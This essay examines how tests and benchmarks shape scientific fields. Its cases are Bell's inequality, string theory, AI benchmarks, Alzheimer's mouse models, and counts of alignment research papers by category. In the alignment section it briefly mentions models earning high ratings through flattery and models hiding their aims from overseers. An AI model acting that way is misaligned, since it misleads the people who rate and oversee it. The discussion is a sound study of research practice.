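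In 1964 John Bell, who also found the flaw in von Neumann's proof that Grete Hermann had found earlier, showed that an experiment could bear on it. The version that John Clauser and three colleagues published in 1969 is easier to follow. Two particles fly apart to two observers, each of whom makes one of two possible measurements. Every result is either +1 or −1. Suppose the particles carry all their answers with them, *A* and *A*′ for the first observer's measurements, *B* and *B*′ for the second's, and that neither observer's choice affects the other particle. Then

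*A*(*B* − *B*′) + *A*′(*B* + *B*′)

is always +2 or −2, because one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Its average over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics predicts that for some measurements the average reaches 2√2, or about 2.83.

Physicists were slow to take up this problem even though they could test it, which counts against the idea that people rush to testable problems. Hardly anyone cited Bell's paper for several years. Clauser and Stuart Freedman carried out the first test at Berkeley in 1972, and the result agreed with quantum mechanics, but Clauser then struggled to find an academic post. When Alain Aspect told Bell in 1975 that he planned a better experiment, Bell first asked whether Aspect had a permanent job.

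The historian Olival Freire describes this stigma in *The Quantum Dissidents* (2015). Many physicists believed that the founders of the theory had settled such questions, and that anyone who reopened them was not doing real physics. According to David Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011), the editor of the *Physical Review*, the leading American journal, told referees to reject papers on interpretation unless they contained quantitative predictions for new experiments. So physicists' preference for testable work helped keep the subject small, even after Bell had made part of it testable.

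A small community kept the subject going through a summer school, a typed newsletter and, from 1975, a discussion group in Berkeley whose members mostly lacked regular physics jobs. One member proposed a way to send signals faster than light. It did not work, but while finding out why, other physicists proved in 1982 that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. This result is now a basic principle of quantum cryptography.

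The subject grew much faster in the 1990s, after Artur Ekert showed in 1991 that Bell's test could reveal whether somebody was eavesdropping on a secret key. This gave governments and companies a reason to fund the research. Bell's paper now has more than ten thousand citations, and Aspect, Clauser and Anton Zeilinger shared the Nobel Prize in 2022.

The engineered mice suggested that easier access to a test draws people in, but biologists already wanted to answer the questions they studied with those mice, whereas most physicists had dismissed the question Bell's test addressed. Their indifference was somewhat reasonable, because anyone confident that quantum mechanics would pass had little to learn from the experiment, and it did pass. But they did not foresee how later physicists would use the effect.

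### Proof, consistency and taste

Pure mathematicians do no experiments on nature, but their subject is not short of tests, because a proof shows whether an attempt has worked and other mathematicians can usually check it. This test can still weaken, as it did in the early twentieth century when a group of Italian geometers who led the study of algebraic surfaces came to rely more and more on intuition. By the 1930s some of their leaders were defending results that turned out to be false, and outsiders could not tell which theorems to trust. Oscar Zariski, André Weil and others had to rebuild the subject with stricter methods. The Italians had students, prestige and a shared sense of what was right, which shows that none of these can replace a proof.

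Mathematicians also cannot use proof to decide which theorems are worth having, so they depend on one another's taste, which newcomers learn from the community.

String theory is a harder case. It describes particles as tiny vibrating strings and is meant to unite gravity with the other forces. Its most distinctive effects probably appear only at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest collider can reach. Many physicists still took it up. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that an inconsistency that spoiled many similar theories cancels out in some versions of string theory, and within two years physicists were writing hundreds of string theory papers a year.

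String theorists had no experiment to test their theory, but they had calculations that could turn out wrong. In 1991 four physicists used ideas from string theory to count certain curves on a six-dimensional shape, and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians had used a computer and got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their program, and the corrected number matched the physicists'. The match was an impressive check on the mathematics, although it didn't test whether the world is made of strings. String theory is doable in Fujimura's sense, because a student can finish a calculation, a referee can check it, and a department will hire people who do such calculations well.

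In 2006 Lee Smolin and Peter Woit each published a book arguing that this had gone too far. Woit complained that string theory makes no prediction that could prove it wrong. One reason is that it seems to allow about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, by a common estimate. Smolin argued that string theorists had come to dominate hiring in their part of physics more than the evidence for their ideas justified, so a young physicist who preferred a rival approach risked having no career.

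The string theorist Joseph Polchinski replied that physicists had judged for themselves where progress was most likely, and had kept finding it. String theory had, for example, reproduced a formula for the entropy of some black holes that physicists had earlier derived in another way. The philosopher Richard Dawid went further, arguing in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that physicists can have some confidence in an untested theory if they have searched hard for alternatives without success, if it explains things it was not designed to explain, and if similar theories in the same tradition have later passed tests.

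Dawid's argument from the lack of alternatives is weak if Smolin is right about hiring, because a field that employs few people to look for alternatives will not find many. The tradition's record is also mixed. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, as theorists had expected, but in the collider's first decade they found none of the supersymmetric particles that many theorists had expected. Consistency and shared judgement can evidently sustain a large field for decades, but they are much less useful for deciding when to stop.

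### Which comes first

A research community can form before, after or alongside the tests in its field. Relativists organised before quasars were discovered, while Bell's test existed for many years before a community of any size formed around it. The phage group developed its community and its tests together. So a field can grow without an experiment, and may stay small even after it gets one.

Yet members of all these communities could check something, even if it was far from the question they ultimately cared about. Relativists and string theorists could find mistakes in each other's calculations. No field in these cases grew large without an agreed way to tell good work from bad. That may be because fields without one cannot grow, or because historians and sociologists mostly write about groups that succeeded. Frickel hopes to identify movements systematically across many disciplines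 and decades, perhaps from publication records. Such a count would have to include groups that met for a few years, could not agree on what counted as progress, and broke up, but those groups are the least likely to have left a record.

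## How a test can change the problem it was built to study

A test built to draw researchers to a neglected problem can also change what they work on. Most tests measure a proxy, something measurable that researchers study in place of what they care about. Once jobs and grants depend on the proxy, people may find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. For example, an image classifier can score well at recognizing cows just by learning that they usually stand on grass. Researchers may also move to the part of the problem that the test covers and neglect the rest. An approach that scores badly at first may die out because its supporters cannot publish or find jobs, even if it would eventually have outperformed the others.

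In the toy model, a new test can do more harm than good when researchers crowd into the part of the problem it covers. Suppose 80 researchers work on a problem with two parts, worth 1 and 3, and progress on one part does not help with the other. At first *k* is 0.01 for both parts. A new test for the part worth 1 then raises its *k* to 0.05.

| How colleagues give credit | Researchers on smaller / larger part before the test | Total value | Researchers on smaller / larger part after the test | Total value |
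|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally for both parts | 40 / 40 | 1.32 | 80 / 0 | 0.98 |
| In proportion to importance | 0 / 80 | 1.65 | 34 / 46 | 1.92 |

If both parts earn the same credit, everyone moves to the part with the test, and the field achieves less than before. If credit follows importance, the test helps, and the total comes close to the best possible value of 1.99.

### How AI research got its benchmarks

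AI research spent its first thirty years without an agreed way to tell good work from bad. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the field's history from 1956 to 2021 using 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers. The founders disagreed about what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought machines should reason by formal logic, while Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many simple parts working together. Their computers were too weak to settle the disagreement, so researchers demonstrated their ideas on toy problems such as moving virtual blocks.

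DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid generously anyway. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and a history that DARPA commissioned describes them relying on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings. Funding collapsed in the late 1980s, after companies oversold programs built from hand-written rules.

In 1985 a DARPA manager, Allen Sears, proposed a competition in which teams would write programs to transcribe speech. DARPA would score the programs on recordings the teams had not seen. The most accurate team would win the grant, but every team would have to share its methods. Researchers now call such a combination of task, dataset and score a benchmark. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one. The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach, which linguists had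 dismissed as "dumb engineering", won easily.

Counting correctly transcribed words was a crude measure because it ignored meaning and gave every word equal weight. But it settled an argument that years of debate had not. Other branches of AI copied the idea, and a record score gradually became almost a requirement for publishing at the leading conferences.

### From many methods to one

Benchmarks took time to make the field uniform. Through the 1990s and 2000s, researchers worked on several families of methods that had similar accuracy but different strengths. Some were easy to interpret, and others came with mathematical guarantees. Papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could look good even if it did not hold the accuracy record.

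Then, in 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design closely resembled that of a 1989 network. The main difference was size. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, trained on graphics chips, while the earlier network had about 10,000. Koch and Peterson found that publications on neural networks rose sharply from 2013, while publications on other methods stayed flat and became a shrinking share of the field. Tables that listed only accuracy largely replaced the plots of accuracy against the amount of data.

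Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. They argue that when a record score is the way to get published, the safest project is to slightly improve the current best system. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that large networks are so opaque that theorists and reviewers struggle to judge them by anything other than benchmark scores, so the field relies on benchmarks even more.

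It is hard to say how much of this the benchmarks caused. Cheap computing, huge datasets and money from companies such as Google arrived at about the same time, and neural networks made better use of them than other methods did. The other methods may have faded because they were worse, in which case the benchmarks worked as intended. Koch and Peterson accept that the monoculture may have brought the field closer to its long-standing goal of general AI than free exploration had.

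Benchmarks had also helped neural networks when they were unpopular. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around them and doubts that the field would have changed its mind so soon without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood. In both speech recognition and image recognition, benchmark results forced experts to take seriously an approach they had looked down on. But a benchmark helps an unpopular approach only once the approach can score well. The 1989 design had to wait 23 years for the chips and data that let it win, and a small group of enthusiasts kept the subject going in the meantime.

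In 2017 two researchers used an award speech to compare deep learning, the training of large neural networks, to alchemy, because so little theory explained it. Yann LeCun, who had built the 1989 network, replied that sticking to methods because they can be studied theoretically was like searching for lost keys under a street light. Critics of benchmarks make the same complaint about sticking to methods because they can be scored. A field that accepts only proofs, or only scores, will favour work that does well on that test.

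### A few datasets for most of the work

To see whether researchers were crowding onto the same tests, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, analysed 26,691 machine learning papers on 133 tasks, such as recognising faces or judging whether a review is positive. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. For *n* datasets, where *x*ᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset *i* and *x̄* is the average, it is

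*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

with a small correction for tasks that have few datasets. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one.

After adjusting for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. The median task had reached 0.60 by 2020. A task with ten datasets would score 0.60 if one dataset accounted for 64% of the use and the other nine for 4% each.

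Many of the popular datasets were built for other tasks. In half of the tasks, these borrowed datasets made up at least 57.8% of use. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images used a dataset made for that purpose. Most tasks had more datasets built for them than borrowed ones, but researchers used the purpose-built ones less. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Language researchers borrowed less, and their dataset use became concentrated more slowly, perhaps because text is easier to collect and label.

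Later papers also find that researchers concentrate on a few datasets. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used one of the five most popular. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, a set of recordings made from a car, although many robots do not drive. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that research on recommending products and films still relies heavily on a few datasets.

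A field needs to concentrate its work to some extent so that people can compare results, which was the purpose of Delbrück's phage treaty. Koch and colleagues accept this, and they did not measure whether the borrowed datasets misled anyone. But *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over scores, cites evidence that the choice of test set often affects which model scores best more than the method does. If so, a field that settles on one dataset may mistake high scores that come from a quirk of that dataset for progress.

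### The defence of shared tasks

The statistician David Donoho thinks shared tasks are a large part of why computational research has moved so fast. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), he writes that when researchers share their data and runnable code and compete on a common challenge, a newcomer can download the best entry, run it, change one part and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". When Netflix offered a million dollars for better film recommendations, it supplied the data and the challenge, but most teams did not share their code, so rivals could not build directly on their work.

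Statisticians had expected public test sets to fail, because when thousands of people tune their programs against the same test, the programs should eventually fit its chance quirks. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says they worked although they shouldn't have. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also from the institute, treats as an open question why heavily reused tests still rank models reliably.

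This can be true even if rankings change from one test set to another. A reused benchmark may still identify the best image classifier for one kind of photograph without showing which is best for medical scans. In machine learning, then, the evidence that the field has narrowed seems stronger than the evidence that people merely learn to beat the test.

### AI tools and the range of topics

Other sciences may also narrow as their researchers adopt AI, because AI tools work best where data are plentiful. Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology (*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, *Nature*, 2026). They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

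Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, which is some evidence against the idea that it arises only because successful scientists are quicker to adopt new tools.

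To measure the range of topics, the researchers used software that represents each paper's title and abstract as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of papers and measured the distance from each sample's average position to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. The difference appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that people were working in parallel without building on each other's results.

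Hao and colleagues then asked why scientists used AI more on some topics than others. The availability of data made a difference, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost none. They worry that scientists will neglect questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are necessarily scarce.

The 4.63% figure compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. It doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% fewer topics. Only 0.75% of papers used AI, so it could hardly have had such an effect. Papers that share any method will tend to use some of the same words, which could bring them closer together on this measure. Comparing AI with another popular method, such as gene sequencing, would show how much of the narrowing is specific to AI. Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

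Other researchers doubt that AI must narrow science. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) argues that, in theory, AI could either increase or reduce creativity overall, because it can speed up search near existing knowledge while hampering search farther away. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which the effect depends on how capable the AI is. Weak or moderate AI makes familiar work easier, so scientists do more of it, but sufficiently capable AI leads them to try more novel work. Most of the period that Hao and colleagues studied came before today's language models, so their data cannot show whether AI has since passed the point at which Gans's models predict more novel work.

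Most evidence on newer systems still points to narrowing. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had AI agents generate 219,655 research ideas and found them more tightly clustered than human papers in the same areas. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants*, reports that American grant proposals written with AI are closer to recently funded topics, and that proposals that used AI heavily won NIH funding more often. However, Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports that models that reason before answering explore a wider range of hypotheses than models that do not. This finding, from a co-author of the *Nature* study, gives Gans some support.

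AI may also make the shortage of tests matter more. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If hypotheses become easy to produce but not to test, fields with quick tests will gain the most.

### Mice with the wrong kind of Alzheimer's disease

Mice do not naturally develop Alzheimer's disease, so researchers give them human genes that cause plaques, which are clumps of a protein called amyloid, to form in their brains. Nearly all the widely used mice carry mutations that cause a rare inherited form of the disease, which accounts for fewer than 5% of patients. The other patients usually fall ill late in life, through a mixture of ageing, many genes and their environment. Many of these mice also produce the mutant protein at five to ten times the normal level.

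These mice are popular partly because they produce results quickly. In one strain, 5XFAD, plaques appear at two months of age, so a laboratory can soon see whether a drug removes them. In *From a mouse*, Egan, Vesterinen and colleagues (2016) found 427 publications reporting tests of 357 treatments on 11,118 such animals.

Few of the successes carried over to people. *Microglia and monocytes in inflammatory CNS disease* reports that about 99.6% of Alzheimer's drugs in clinical trials between 2002 and 2012 failed. *A patient advocating for transparent science in rare disease research* estimates that, across medicine, about 10% of drugs that work in animals eventually succeed in humans. The experimental vaccine AN1792 reduced plaques and preserved thinking in mice. It did not help patients, and 6% of those who received it developed inflammation of the brain and its lining, according to *A Review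 of the Current Mammalian Models of Alzheimer's Disease*.

Not every failure was due to the mice, since some drugs may have reached patients too late in the disease to help. *Progress towards improving mouse models for preclinical testing of treatments* (Sasner, Rangel-Barajas and Oblak, 2026) credits the mice with preparing the way for lecanemab and donanemab, two antibodies against amyloid that modestly slow the disease and that American regulators approved in 2023 and 2024. Tests in the mice had also pointed to the risk of brain swelling and small bleeds, which some patients suffer. The mice were therefore a good test of whether a drug removes amyloid and what harm that might do, but a poor test of whether it treats Alzheimer's disease in general.

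The mutations that make older strains of mice convenient to study also make them unlike most Alzheimer's patients. Mice that better represent the common form of the disease are slower to work with. Sasner and colleagues, whose institutions build and distribute such mice, describe a strain with two of the main genetic risk factors for that form. It still had no plaques at 24 months, which is old age for a mouse.

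### When a proxy helps

Researchers need to check that success on a proxy predicts success on the real problem, as they do with surrogate endpoints in drug trials. Sasner and colleagues call this predictive validity. They distinguish it from construct validity, which means that a model has the same causes as the disease, and face validity, which means that it looks like the disease. The newer mice have better construct validity, but nobody has yet tested whether they predict drug effects any better. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) raises a similar concern about machine learning, where scientists use benchmarks to support claims that the benchmarks were not designed for. Alignment researchers who deliberately train a model to misbehave, in order to study the misbehaviour, also need evidence of predictive validity. They need to check more than once, because a score that predicted success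 before anyone tried to raise it may stop doing so afterwards.

Several proxies are better than one if they go wrong in different ways. Suppose researchers screen 100 drug candidates and choose the one with the best score. If scores and real benefits follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen drug will on average be about 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical candidate. Averaging four tests of this quality with unrelated errors raises the correlation to 1/√(1 + 3/4), or 0.76, and the advantage to about 1.9 standard deviations. If all four tests have the same errors, averaging them doesn't help. By 2025 researchers had described over 280 mouse models of Alzheimer's disease, but so many are built on the same few mutations that they provide far fewer than 280 independent tests.

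Researchers should also stop using a test once it no longer separates good attempts from better ones. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from the 1990s, has 10,000 test images. A program that gets 99.7% of them right makes 30 mistakes, and one that makes 25 may just be luckier. In 2017 researchers introduced Fashion-MNIST, which uses pictures of clothes in the same format, because the digits had become too easy and too heavily used. The shared format made it easy to switch, but a new test has no past scores to compare against. A public leaderboard for the old digits is still running.

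## How alignment research divides its effort

Alignment researchers publish much of their work at the machine learning conferences where a record score became almost a requirement, so they may favour problems where progress can be scored. Language models can now sort tens of thousands of papers by topic, which makes it possible to check this.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify 55,794 papers by their titles and abstracts. These were all the papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which came too late to include. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in the incomplete year 2026, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

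Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, sorted 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 in a similar way. They used ten venues, adding a general AI conference, three venues on language processing and three on AI ethics. They mainly wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers mentions these communities in its abstract. Their counts also show what safety researchers work on.

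| Category | What researchers do | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten venues, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as intended | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 286 | 422 |
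| Safeguards | Build filters and other defences around a model | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | Look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily judge | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Measure whether a model could, say, carry out a cyberattack | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | Watch a running model for bad behaviour | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study what can go wrong when AI systems interact | 45 | 19 |
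| Scheming and deception | Study whether a model hides its aims from its overseers | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and goals | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | Propose rules and ways to enforce them | 26 | 21 |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it were misaligned | 9 | 2 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 | 6 |
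| Misalignment model organisms | Train a model to show a suspected failure, in order to study it | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | Study whether models could help people make biological weapons | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems can be harmed | 2 | 1 |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Score models for harmful or biased output | not a category | 91 |
| Auditing | Have outsiders examine a system | not a category | 13 |

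The categories fall in a similar order in both columns, but the two studies are not independent. Both gave DeepSeek models only the papers' titles and abstracts, and used almost the same list of categories. Silva and Oduro did check their results with a model from another family, which put 85% of a sample of papers in the same broad topic group as DeepSeek's had.

### How much depends on the definition

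For the years that both studies cover, the totals are 1,320 papers at the three conferences and 2,182 at the ten venues. The gap would be wider if Silva and Oduro had not used a second filter to drop nearly a third of their candidate papers, whose abstracts mentioned safety only in passing. This second filter is the least certain part of their method. Their two models also agreed on 85% of papers at this step, but much of that agreement could be chance because most papers pass. One of the researchers read the 34 abstracts on which the models disagreed and found that the first model was right about 29.

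Both studies define safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe in highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) uses a broader definition that also covers the ordinary robustness of any machine learning system, and counts 2,874 papers at twelve venues as purely about safety. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety with papers in their own collection. Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27% of these as safety and 32% as general machine learning.

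The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group that tracks science and technology, uses an even broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few side effects. By that definition, researchers in the United States published 11,829 articles between 2019 and 2024, according to ETO's *AI safety*. That was 21% of the world's total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. American output grew by 66% over those years, while the narrow kind of safety paper at the three conferences became 41 times as common. Research on highly capable systems has therefore grown much faster, so the growth of "AI safety research" depends on which definition is used.

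### Which categories have a score

The categories differ in whether researchers usually have an automatic score for what they are trying to achieve. Red-teamers can count how many attacks succeed, and people who build filters can count how many attacks their filters stop. Interpretability researchers can measure many things, such as how closely a simplified description reproduces a model's internal activity, but they have no agreed measure of whether the description would reveal a hidden aim. Researchers on scalable oversight often have a weak supervisor judge answers that the experimenters can check, as a stand-in for answers that nobody can check. Those who study scheming or control likewise use today's models as stand-ins for more capable ones. Researchers in agent foundations and policy usually have no automatic score.

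| | Three conferences | Ten venues |
|---|---|---|
| Usually an automatic score (alignment training, adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, monitoring, biorisk, and evaluations of harm or dangerous capabilities) | 1,351 (58%) | 1,192 (55%) |
| A score only for a stand-in (interpretability, scalable oversight, multi-agent safety, scheming, control, model organisms, auditing) | 914 (39%) | 925 (42%) |
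| Usually no automatic score (agent foundations, policy, strategy, AI welfare) | 63 (3%) | 65 (3%) |

The division between the first two rows is not very reliable. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers at the three conferences, and counting its existing scores as good enough would move it to the first row, raising that row from 58% to 86%. Alignment training makes up another 20%. Its scores often come from human raters, or from a model that imitates them, and a system can earn high ratings through flattery. Moving alignment training to the second row would cut the first from 58% to 38%. The 3% in the last row is more reliable, because no reasonable reclassification would make it large. Some work without an automatic score can still be checked. Much work in agent foundations, for example, consists of proofs, which show that the mathematics is right but not that it will help anyone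 align a system.

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kind of evidence each paper uses. They found automated metrics in 93.8% of safety papers, compared with 68.5% of ethics papers. Only about 1% of safety papers used data from human participants, and 0.8% drew on systems already in use. Since 93.8% is far more than the 55% in the first row, most papers on interpretability and oversight must also report a score. The figure is good evidence that published safety research uses scores, but not that those scores measure safety, and it may partly reflect what conference reviewers accept.

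Theory has become a much smaller share of alignment research. Among the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, agent foundations fell from 17.6% in 2020 (6 of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about 8 of 1,282). The theorists stayed, but nearly all the newcomers worked on other topics, especially attacking, training and constraining language models.

As with the malaria papers and the human genes, these counts cannot show whether 3% is too little.

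### What the conferences leave out

These counts are biased mainly because much alignment research never goes to a conference. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) had to include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers in its set of 1,780 safety papers, because new safety work often comes out as preprints and blog posts. Conference proceedings are most likely to miss theory, since a theorist may have no experiment to report, and very new topics, since these have no established reviewers.

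The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, an annual survey, gives some idea of the size of this bias because it also covers posts on internet forums. Its 2025 edition sorts about 800 links into some 70 research agendas. It lists 22 pieces of work on control from a single year, whereas the three conferences published 9 in eight years. It lists 65 pieces under theory, about a third as many as under interpretability, whereas the conferences published one paper on agent foundations for every 24 on interpretability. The comparison is rough, because the survey's theory section is broader than agent foundations and the same work can appear under two agendas. Still, the shortage of control papers at the conferences clearly has more to do with the conferences than with how much control research is being done.

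The survey has the same bias in a milder form. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025) says that it tries to include early and unclear ideas but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one could already write a paper about. The work it misses is probably harder to test than the work it found. The true share of effort on hard-to-test problems is therefore probably higher than the 3% from the conferences, though nobody knows by how much.

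The survey's editors also guessed which of 13 core problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The list of problems comes from the alignment researcher davidad and reflects one view of the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 29 agendas to the problem of goals that fail to carry over to new situations, 26 to the danger that a superintelligence could fool its human supervisors, and 24 to the difficulty of specifying human values. Those three problems account for 79 of the 128 matches. It matches only 6 agendas to corrigibility (getting a system to accept correction or shutdown) and none to the problem that a plan good enough to prevent catastrophe may be too complicated for people to verify.

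The one problem without any agenda is about something people cannot check, which suggests that the field may neglect problems that are hard to test. However, an agenda is counted here for what it might achieve, even if its researchers only experiment on today's chatbots, so a count of 26 agendas does not mean 26 direct attempts to supervise a superintelligence. An agenda with one person also counts as much as one with hundreds. The survey leaves out policy, although some of the problems are partly political, such as a competitor deploying an unsafe system first.

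### Counting people

Headcounts don't depend on where people publish. In a September 2025 tally of organisations, the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same person had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough and come largely from organisations' websites. They miss many university researchers who do not describe their work as AI safety, and one organisation is listed twice. They are also probably out of date, since 2,000 to 2,500 people are forecast to complete AI safety fellowships in 2026, though not all of them will stay in the field.

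The tally puts each organisation in a single category. Of the 620 people at active organisations, 122 are at organisations that mainly do interpretability, 11 at those that mainly do control and 8 at those that mainly do agent foundations. Agent foundations therefore has 1.3% of the people, almost the same as its 1.2% share of papers at the three conferences, so theorists' preference for posting on forums does not fully explain the small number of papers. Agent foundations used to be larger, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which once accounted for more than half of its people in this tally, switched from research to advocacy in 2024.

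People also disagree about whom to count. In *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett (2026) argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning a superintelligence. They could name the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably one newly announced organisation, and some scattered individuals. One researcher replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work. The two estimates differ mainly in whether they include efforts to make present systems safer step by step, which the researcher thought were likely to remain useful as systems improve. Nguyen and Barnett later called their original title "unnecessarily provocative".

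Company research is hard to count from outside. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) classified 59 posts from OpenAI's blog and 86 from Anthropic's by title, and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But these trends are weak evidence about how a company's staff spend their time, because the company may have started to blog more about its products.

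### Why the field has grown since 2023

After ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, safety's share of papers at the three conferences rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 1.5% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024. This fits the view that researchers move toward problems they can test. Alignment researchers had long worried about systems that did not exist, and now anybody could run an experiment on a capable language model in an afternoon. But money and public attention arrived at the same time, as did thousands of researchers who wanted to work on language models for all sorts of reasons, and these could also explain the rise.

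*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reports that papers on generative AI at the leading machine learning and language conferences increased from about 900 in 2022 to about 9,000 in 2025, or from 15% to 50% of the total. If the 48 safety papers of 2022 had also multiplied by ten, there would have been 480 in 2025. There were 744, so growth at the same pace as generative AI would account for about two-thirds of them. This calculation is rough because the two studies used different venues and methods. By *Brainrot*'s broader definition, safety papers rose from about 600 to just over 2,000, much more slowly than generative AI papers.

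Some of the growth may also have little to do with worries about misalignment. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports that preference alignment, which means training a model on human ratings, passed 200 papers a year by 2025, as did two other language-model topics, reasoning and the handling of long texts. Preference alignment is a form of alignment training, but companies also rely on it to make chatbots pleasant to use.

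The organised safety community accounts directly for only a small part of the growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* checked the full text of 954 safety papers from 2026 against a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a link for only 150 (16%). In 2019, 5 of 9 safety papers had such a link. The check missed about a tenth of affiliations, too few to change the result much. The list includes companies such as Google DeepMind, so the outsiders are not just company employees. As with the early oncogene researchers, the community may still have framed the questions and produced the methods that outsiders took up.

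Many of the outsiders may simply want publications, as the reward view predicts. A former financial trader new to AI safety had the model Claude summarise nearly 4,000 papers, and concluded in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* that most were not substantive and came from people seeking citations and good jobs. But this conclusion is one newcomer's impression, and a field with good tests and sincere researchers would also produce many minor papers.

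Chalkidis and Søgaard give the closest example of a problem that received attention but lacked tests. The press and academics outside machine learning have worried a lot about people losing skills through reliance on AI, or becoming addicted to chatbots. Yet only 10 of the 18,000 papers at the leading venues in 2025 dealt with such threats to users' minds, and none dealt with the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that this is partly because these harms are hard to identify early and cannot be measured in a single exchange with a chatbot, and partly because academics prefer problems on which they can expect progress. They also blame regulation, company interests and industry's influence over universities, and they say that all these explanations rest heavily on their own perception. The case supports the view that attention alone is not enough to produce research, but the shortage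 of papers may have other causes. Companies have no reason to fund research that would lead people to use their products less, and psychologists may be studying the same harms and publishing elsewhere.

AI ethics researchers also gained language models to experiment on, and the public worried about bias and privacy too. But Silva and Oduro found that ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Perhaps new money went specifically to safety, or perhaps ethics researchers gained less from language models because they already had fairness measures and real systems to study, whereas many alignment researchers had previously had almost nothing of the kind.

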